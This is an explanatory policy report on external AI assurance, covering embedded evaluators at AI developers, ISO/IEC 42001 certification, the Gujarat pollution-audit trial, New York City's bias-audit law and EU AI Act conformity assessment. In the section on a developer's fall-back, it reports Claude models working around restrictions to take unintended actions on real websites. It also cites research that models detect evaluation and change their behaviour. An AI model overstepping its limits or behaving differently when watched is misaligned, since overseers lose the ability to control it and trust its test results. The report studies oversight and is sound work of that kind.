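METR may not have forced the admission, because five days is a short time for a company to reach such a decision and Anthropic may already have been preparing the statement. Anthropic also did not adopt METR's reasoning, since METR had estimated a speed-up that was already happening. The statement carries more weight because it is in registration documents, where investors suing over a false claim have less to prove.

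Readers outside Anthropic cannot properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic argued that this evidence could help other developers go faster, which may be a good reason to withhold it.

Anthropic had widened METR's access shortly before, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

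In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The arrangement involves more organisations than Anthropic's, which gives one assessor more freedom to examine areas the company did not expect. The agreed scope limits the assessments because the most serious problem may be one that neither side thought to include.

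The comparison with bank examiners also leaves out their legal authority. A bank cannot turn an examiner away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Experts appointed by the Commission under its August regulation would be closer to bank examiners, since a provider could be fined for refusing them access to a model.

Access of this kind is valuable partly because tests alone are becoming less reliable. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. An embedded assessor can instead read records of how a model behaved in ordinary work. Rost also rates voluntary commitments by the leading developers as the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements the paper compares, which include the EU Act. The ratings are one person's judgement, as Rost acknowledges, but embedded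 access does show this weakness, because the developer decides who gets access and what they may publish.

### A fall-back that a developer used

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

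This was a real fall-back, with a trigger (the discovery that models had acted on outside sites), a safe state (testing without a live internet connection) and people to make the change (Anthropic's own staff). An evaluator with access to the company's systems could easily verify it by trying to reach an outside website from a test environment. However, tests without the internet reveal less about how an agent will behave once customers connect it.

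The suspension does not appear to have come from Anthropic's framework. Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy is organised around what models can do and how much catastrophic risk they pose, and it has no rule for cutting off internet access when a model leaves its test environment. Anthropic seems to have devised the response about ten weeks after it first disclosed that Claude had broken into outside systems. A written trigger, such as any unplanned contact with an outside computer, could have brought the suspension forward to July.

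California's law would not necessarily have required a trigger for cutting off access. SB 53 makes developers explain how they respond to "critical safety incidents", but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Unwanted actions on a website would usually meet neither definition. The EU code's rule on near misses is broader. If Anthropic or another signatory concludes that the episode points to an unacceptable risk from its own models, it must review its framework without waiting for the annual review, and the AI Office will be able to see from the log of changes whether it added one.

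## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and independent audit

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, and evaluators work inside their offices by invitation. ISO/IEC 42001 is more uniform. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023 as a voluntary management system standard for any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI. Its requirements concern how the organisation runs itself, and an organisation that follows them can hire an outside body to certify that it does. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024).

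### What the standard requires

An organisation first writes its own criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. It then identifies what could go wrong with its AI, estimates the consequences and, where it can, the likelihood, and compares the results with those criteria. A separate impact assessment covers how each system could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse. For example, a bank might list mostly bad loans among its own risks, but in the impact assessment it must also consider the effects on people it refuses to lend to.

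Next, the organisation chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk. An annex lists 38 of them, from a written AI policy to logs of what a system does in use. None is compulsory in every case, and an organisation can add its own. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. Management must approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

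Internal audits check at planned intervals whether the organisation follows the standard and its own rules. When they find a failure, the organisation has to correct it, look for the cause, check whether it could happen elsewhere, and later review whether the correction worked.

ISO/IEC 42001 is risk-based because its controls depend on the risk assessment, but it sets no risk levels and no minimum amount of testing for a dangerous system. It is weaker on fall-back plans. The guidance on technical documents mentions a plan for managing failures, which "can include" returning to an earlier version or turning off features, but these are examples, and an organisation does not have to justify ignoring the guidance. The passage does not define a safe state or include a test of the plan.

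### How a company gets its certificate

An imaginary company sells software that finds tumours in chest X-rays and also uses AI to sort job applications. It applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certification body, which is itself subject to ISO/IEC 17021-1, for all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, for AI management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the clauses of both standards in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

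The company proposes a scope, which could be the X-ray business alone. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks connected with that software. The recruitment tool can stay outside the scope, so a customer who reads only "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" may wrongly assume that the certificate covers it too. The company must also declare any material it will not show, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that material, the audit cannot go ahead.

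In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, which is normally on site, they interview staff, watch processes and examine records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. They record each failure against a specific requirement, with the evidence. They may not suggest a solution, because they would then be auditing their own advice.

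A major failure casts doubt on whether the management system works. The certifier must verify that the company has corrected it before issuing a certificate. If the certifier cannot verify this within six months, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor failure, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

Auditors look at samples, and they have to tell the company so. Suppose a larger company has 100 AI systems, five of them without an impact assessment, and the auditors pick ten at random. The chance that they pick none of the five is

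(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 58%

so the audit would more likely than not miss the problem.

The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second years and a full recertification audit in the third. A surveillance audit need not cover the whole system, but it always covers complaints, changes and earlier failures. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit. If the company does not fix the problems in time, the certifier must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope, but the company pays no fine.

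### Why a certificate is not a test result

Suppose the X-ray company decides that its software may miss at most 10% of tumours in sharp scans. In tests, the software misses 8% in sharp scans and 35% in blurred ones. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company name poor image quality as an acceptable reason for falling short if it documents how it will deal with the problem. The company writes that a filter will recognise blurred scans and send them to a radiologist. It tests the filter on 20 blurred scans, and the filter catches them all. But those scans were all very blurred, and in ordinary use the filter catches only half of blurred scans.

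Of 200 blurred scans that show a tumour, 100 now go to the radiologist, who we assume finds every tumour. The software reads the other 100 and misses the tumour in 35. The miss rate for blurred scans is therefore 35 / 200 = 17.5%, well above the limit the company set for sharp scans.

The auditors would find a criterion, a test result that meets it, a written procedure for blurred scans, a record of a successful trial and a radiologist who knows about the job. All of these are genuine, and the company can get its certificate without the auditors running any scans through the software.

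A good auditor could still find the fault. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to monitor whether its controls work, so the auditor might ask what share of blurred scans the filter has caught since launch, and record a failure if nobody had counted. That would be a benefit of outside audit, but the company could correct the failure by starting to count, and the standard does not specify what share the filter must catch.

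According to NABCB, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and the certified company may not put the certifier's mark on its software or packaging. CEPA, a think tank, points out that OpenAI's certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT, and that Anthropic's does not mean nobody can misuse Claude.

### Who checks the certifier

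Accreditation bodies assess the certifiers. Each country usually has one, such as ANAB in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands. ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, and according to DQS, a German certifier accredited by ANAB, certificates issued under ANAB accreditation are recognized internationally. Some certifiers still hold several accreditations, including the British certifier BSI, which is accredited by all three bodies.

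ISO (2025) presents ISO/IEC 42006 as a supplement to the general rules for certifiers. One of its two main subjects is auditor competence. An auditor needs education equivalent to a university degree, four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in this type of audit. One year is not much preparation for judging the quality of a company's robustness tests, but the team as a whole must have the necessary technical knowledge and can bring in experts. Until the end of 2027, a lead auditor's experience may come from information security audits instead of AI audits.

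Certifiers must also be independent. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, data protection, information security or risk management, carry out their internal audits, or outsource the certification audit to another firm. These rules are stricter than anything in the White House Accord, which promises outside auditors but does not define their independence. The company being certified still chooses the certifier and pays its fees.

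The first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates were issued before there were specific rules for issuing them. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42006, which supplied those rules, appeared in July 2025, nineteen months after the standard it supports. ANAB had accredited its first certifier, Schellman, in September 2024 under the more general requirements. An early certificate may be sound, but a buyer should know that the auditors worked under looser rules.

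Tesseract Academy also tried to verify accreditations by searching 9,278 entries in the UKAS register. It found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, although BSI had announced its UKAS accreditation for that standard nine months earlier. Users of the international database of certificates cannot list them by certifier. Tesseract Academy sells checks of suppliers' claims, so it benefits if such claims look hard to verify, but anyone can repeat its register search. It recommends asking a supplier for the certificate number, the date on which the certifier gained accreditation for this standard, and the list of excluded controls. The list is the most useful of these for judging safety. It would show a customer of the X-ray company whether the company had excluded the control on testing.

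### Who holds certificates in 2026

There is no reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026 and adds that ISO keeps no official total. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) does not include the AI standard, but it lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Even if the true number for ISO/IEC 42001 were ten times NovelVista's figure, it would be under 4% of the ISO/IEC 27001 total.

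CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders, but notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft certified only parts of their AI operations. Public bodies hold certificates too, including the Saudi standards organisation, according to BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026). Consultancies have a further motive to get certified, since they can share the experience with clients facing the same questions, as KPMG Canada (2026) said when it announced its own certificate.

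Whether certified organisations have fewer AI accidents is unknown. The best evidence on whether such audits can be trusted comes from pollution control.

### The audit trial in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, as companies do under ISO/IEC 42001. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 plants subject to private audits in two regions and randomly assigned half of them to a scheme with four changes:

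- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how well its readings matched the technicians'.

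Under the old arrangement, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant below the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new scheme cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants in the same period, with a different payer for each group, reported more truthfully under the new scheme, so better auditors do not explain the result.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, as one would expect, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

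Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They do have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped.

The old system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. Yet some audits sold for 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors had probably not taken them all. Plants needed a report to stay open, and they could meet that requirement by buying one that was worthless as evidence.

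ISO/IEC 42001 certification shares several features with the arrangement that failed:

| | Gujarat, old arrangement | Gujarat, trial | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The company |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, very little | Technicians who repeat a fifth of readings | An accreditation body that assesses the certifier |
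| What the auditor examines | Emissions against a legal limit, and the plant's practices | The same | The management system against the standard |
| Who gets the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The company |

The Gujarat evidence is good reason to doubt that rules on competence and independence are enough while the client pays the auditor, but it does not show that 29% of AI certificates are false. Accredited certifiers are supervised more closely than Gujarat's auditors were, and accreditation assessors sometimes observe an audit in progress. A large certifier with an international reputation may also have more to lose than a small local firm.

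The trial's remedy would be harder to apply to AI. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant at the same place, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit to measure against, so a second team could only check whether it found the same failures as the first. Repeating audits would still be worthwhile. If accreditation bodies repeated a fifth of them without warning, a certifier with 50 clients would face about ten repeats per round, and a pattern of missed failures would show up fairly quickly.

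The fall in pollution is the finding that applies least to ISO/IEC 42001. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants cut their emissions because they understood that the regulator, which could fine or close plants that broke the rules, would now receive more reliable reports. More honest ISO/IEC 42001 audits would give companies better information about their own failures, but no authority would receive the results.

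### Voluntary schemes in other industries

Gujarat's audits were compulsory, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary. The most similar voluntary scheme is ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, under which organisations also set their own targets and pay their own certifiers. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities covered by the Clean Air Act in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). They found that certified facilities spent less time in breach of the law, even after allowing for earlier compliance and for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to seek a certificate.

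Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, had no outside audits in its early years. The industry launched it in 1988, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that members' plants had raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable non-member plants between 1988 and 2001. The industry later made outside certification a condition of membership.

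The comparison is at best suggestive evidence that outside audit made the difference, because the studies cover different companies and measure different things, and neither scheme assigned members at random. Responsible Care may also have attracted companies that wanted to repair a poor reputation. It resembles AI developers' pledges more than it resembles ISO/IEC 42001. The ISO 14001 result is more encouraging for certificates, but those facilities were working towards existing legal limits, whereas a certified AI company often has only its own targets.

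Outside audits can also fail completely. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. Weeks earlier, the factory had been certified under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. Declan Walsh and Steven Greenhouse reported in the New York Times that the Italian certifier, RINA, had relied on a local company for the inspection. A court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but the locked exits were still a safety failure. ISO/IEC 42006 would forbid a certifier from using a subcontractor this way for an AI certificate. It would not require an auditor to test safeguards directly, for example by running a blurred scan through the X-ray company's software.

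### How a voluntary certificate becomes hard to refuse

Companies mostly seek ISO/IEC 42001 certificates because customers want them. CEPA calls the standard AI's first global trust mark and describes its value to "nervous corporate customers", who get evidence that an outsider has examined how a supplier manages AI. If a supplier's largest customer makes the certificate a condition of its next contract, the supplier effectively has to get one. Large companies can absorb the cost, but CEPA expects small ones to struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. It also thinks companies will probably choose to follow a separate European quality-management standard, EN 18286, which would add to the cost.

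Public tenders can have the same effect, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) notes. The British government has considered a lighter requirement. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* quotes its plan to build AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool, into public procurement. That would spare small suppliers the cost of an audit, but buyers would have to rely on the suppliers' own answers.

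Gujarat shows the danger of making a certificate compulsory in practice without checking the audit behind it. If customers want only the document, suppliers have an incentive to choose the cheapest and least demanding certifier. A careful customer would also ask for test results on the product it is buying, which the certificate does not include.

Insurers have a better reason to check what certified companies actually do, because they pay when the software fails. An insurer could charge certified companies lower premiums, much as some insurers once made risk management a condition of cover for nanotechnology firms. Over several years, it could also use its claims records to check whether certified companies cause fewer losses, after adjusting for the fact that they were more careful to begin with.

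### Making AI assurance a profession

A certificate's reliability depends on the people who do the audit, and there is no settled profession of AI auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American one, interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, standards or training. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports that the interviewees broadly agreed that an assurer needs technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how much of each an assurer needs and who should certify assurers. Computer Weekly adds that people from several organisations thought their own was best placed to develop the standards.

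They also disagreed about standards. Some wanted them for consistency and a clear idea of the job, while others had found that in practice a standard narrows what an auditor looks at. The X-ray example supports both views. ISO/IEC 42001 may be the reason the auditors asked about blurred scans at all, but it may also lead them to stop once they have seen the procedure.

Groves and colleagues recommend certifying individuals in separate tracks, since auditing AI in finance requires different knowledge from auditing social media. This would improve on ISO/IEC 42006, which requires one year of AI experience but allows it to be in any kind of AI. They don't expect certifying professionals to solve everything, and several of their interviewees doubted that it would make practice more uniform.

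Groves and colleagues define independence more strictly than ISO does. They reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation they examine, and call a paid outside auditor "second-party". ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers must have a contract with each client, so none of their audits is third-party by this definition. The auditors in the Gujarat trial, whom the plants neither chose nor paid, come much closer to meeting it.

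The interviewees thought that reputation and customers' trust would encourage some companies to buy assurance, but that too few would do so without regulation and legal liability. One, who worked on certifying AI audits, thought making audits mandatory was the most straightforward way to build a profession. People who sell audits would gain from such a law, and 15 interviews are too few to show how common the view is. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that a mandate would also need to change who picks and pays the auditor. Plants there already had to be audited every year, yet auditors falsely reported nearly three in ten readings as within the limit.

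## New York City's mandatory bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, employers may not use certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial AI systems.

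DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out three duties. The employer must hire an auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice to candidates must also explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law requires it to agree, for instance because the applicant has a disability. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under the old arrangement in Gujarat.

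These duties fall on employers, most of whom rent their tools from vendors. The EU AI Act instead puts the main burden on the maker of a hiring tool, who can usually assess it without an outside assessor.

New York's requirements do not increase with risk, so a tool that screens out thousands of people needs the same audit as one that ranks ten. An employer that discovers a serious bias must publish it, but the law does not require the employer to stop using the tool or to have another way of choosing candidates ready.

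### The impact ratio

The audit's central figure is the impact ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and compares it with the share for the most selected group. Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 100 women and sends 100 of the men and 42 of the women to an interview:

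- men: 100 / 200 = 50%, so the impact ratio is 0.50 / 0.50 = 1
- women: 42 / 100 = 42%, so the impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and does not determine whether an employer has broken discrimination law. In the example, the women's ratio is just above 0.8, and it would be just below with 39 interviews instead of 42. Local Law 144 allows the employer to use the tool in either case.

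Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, a cutoff that may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25.

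Missing data can change the result as well. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the team could find up to November 2024, and 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The paper calculates how far the published ratios could move if everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. Suppose 30 more people in the first example did not state their sex, and all of them were women. The published ratio would still be 0.84, whether the tool selected or rejected them. If it rejected all 30, the women's actual selection rate would be 42 / 130, or 32%, and their impact ratio would be 0.65. If it selected all 30, their rate would be 72 / 130, or 55%, which is higher than the men's.

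On this assumption, 70% of the ratios the team could check might really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a large share, given that employers present these ratios as test results.

A few audits included no real applicants. The city allows "test data" when an employer has too few past applicants for a meaningful calculation, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor invented applicants and gave them random scores. Random scores tend to produce similar rates for every group, so the results provide no information about the tool.

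### Looking for the audits of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents the law requires. The students acted as job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two recruitment sites. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

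The students found no audit report for about 95% of employers, but the study can't show how many of these were breaking the law. Some may not use an automated tool, or may use one that the law does not cover. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have published the report where the students did not find it, or may have paid for an audit and kept the result secret. Notices are even harder to count, because employers may lawfully send them to applicants by email or mail, and the students did not apply.

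When an employer has not published an audit, the public cannot tell whether it is in breach of the law or exempt from it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". If 300 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, the 18 published reports would mean that 6% had complied. If only 20 did, the figure would be 90%. When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

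The sample consisted mostly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about work such as warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also searched only a few months after enforcement began. But Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching over more than a year and found reports from only 31 organisations, some of them vendors.

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they read were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits they studied. These findings may be consistent, because the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each on average. If 9 in 386 ratios are low and they fall at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one.

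Employers also appear to hide poor results. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when they asked why, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

### The Comptroller's audit

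The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The state auditors tested this by calling 311, the city's public hotline, with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

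The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has confirmed that these were breaches. But the department's single finding is weak evidence that the companies complied, because it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

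The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources meant it acted mainly on complaints. The first point is weak because the 32 companies it checked came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits. The department had therefore looked for breaches among the companies least likely to have ignored the law.

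### Why a binding law had so little effect

The employer decides whether the law applies. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. For example, two employers might rent the same model. One gives the model's score a weight of 40% and the CV and interview 30% each. The other gives the score 30% and the CV and interview 35% each. Both reject people partly because of the score, but only the first needs an audit. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it doesn't apply.

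Voluntary standards also let organizations decide what is assessed. A team using ALTAI can skip questions it considers irrelevant, and a company can leave its recruitment tool outside the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Wright and colleagues would extend the New York City law to any system that turns data about job seekers into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. The law would then cover some tools that have little influence on hiring, but outsiders could tell which employers had to publish audit results, which they can't do now.

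Waiting for complaints works badly because applicants have to know that a tool assessed them, and an employer that illegally sends no notice keeps them from finding out. Applicants also cannot sue under Local Law 144. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's auditors found that it allows proactive enforcement. Either way, the department could read employers' websites without any special power, as the students did. Most voluntary standards do not even have an authority to receive complaints, though an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can investigate them.

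Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, a violation lasting a year could cost $547,500, a substantial sum for most employers. But the expected penalty is low because employers are unlikely to be fined. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance each year of a fine for 60 days at the top rate, the expected cost is 0.01 × 60 × $1,500 = $900. Publishing a bad result may cost far more, because a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use it in a discrimination case. A lawyer might reasonably tell a client with an impact ratio of 0.6 that not publishing carries less financial risk. Voluntary standards have no fines, but they also seldom require companies to publish evidence that could be used against them.

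Finally, Local Law 144 sets no level of bias at which a tool fails. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes that figure and sends the required notices. AI Verify, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 also set no pass mark, so this weakness doesn't depend on whether a standard is binding. It does more harm under Local Law 144, though, because an honest employer takes on a legal risk without gaining any assurance that its tool is acceptable.

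Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. Auditors might then produce results just above it, much as auditors in Gujarat reported many readings just below the pollution limit. A useless tool could also meet the minimum easily, since one that picked candidates at random would tend towards a ratio of 1, though it would not favour anyone. Even so, a minimum would give the department something to enforce besides the existence of a document.

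### What the city has done since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors identified.

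Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, became the department's commissioner at about the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

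More staff would remove the department's excuse for waiting for complaints, but it would still be unclear which employers the law covers, because the definition depends on how much weight each employer gives a tool's score. The City Council has not yet changed the definition, but City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how such tools affect employees.

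### The public record and the market for audits

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it has made public audit results that employers would probably have kept to themselves. Gerchick and colleagues combined 116 audits from 44 reports into an open dataset that anyone can use to compare tools and auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates don't allow such comparisons because they contain no test results.

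The record is incomplete, however, because the city has no central collection of audits and some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues looked for 2024 successors to 25 reports from 2023 and found only 13. Employers may also pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that posted it. Requiring employers to file each audit with the department would cheaply create a central collection and preserve earlier reports. The department would also see, without waiting for a complaint, which employers had stopped filing.

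The law has also created a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms, three of which produced more than half of the reports. One firm, Eticas, built software to automate the work. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the software and the law's shortcomings. Auditors still calculate impact ratios differently, even though the city's rule sets a single formula. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most selected one, as the rule requires.

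Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, which is a little evidence for this view. Its applicants are better off only if the people who now read their applications are fairer than the software was, and the law does not require anyone to audit those people's decisions.

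## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk AI system, such as a hiring tool, is called its provider. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, robustness and other matters. For hiring tools, this duty begins on 2 December 2027. No provider has yet had to complete a conformity assessment for high-risk AI, so there are no results to show whether the procedure will make these systems safer.

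The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, such as software that finds tumours in X-rays.

### From questions to duties

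Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and estimate how serious they are. It must reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and inform and if necessary train the system's users. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

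Many of these duties began as questions in ALTAI, the EU's voluntary self-assessment list:

| Subject | ALTAI (2020) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Did the developer define risks and risk levels? | The provider must reduce risks until the remainder is acceptable (Article 9) |
| Testing | Does reliability testing match what depends on the system? | The provider must test before sale, against thresholds it set beforehand (Article 9) |
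| Fall-back plan | Did the developer define tested plans? | "Backup or fail-safe plans" are one way to achieve robustness (Article 15) |
| Halting the system | Is there a stop button or similar procedure? | Where appropriate, the people in charge must be able to halt it in a safe state (Article 14) |

The law's wording on fall-back plans is weaker than the questionnaire's. Under Article 15, robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. A provider without such a plan is not automatically in breach, but it would have to show that its system copes with faults in some other way. Article 14 is firmer about halting a system, but it does not define the safe state in which the system should halt.

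### Who has to assess the system

Article 43 specifies who carries out the conformity assessment. A notified body is an independent assessor that an EU country has designated to do these assessments.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition in public places | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards or specifications that cover the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
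| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

For some biometric systems, including those meant for the police, a public authority acts as the notified body. Manufacturers may assess their own products only if the law on those products allows it and they have applied official standards that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

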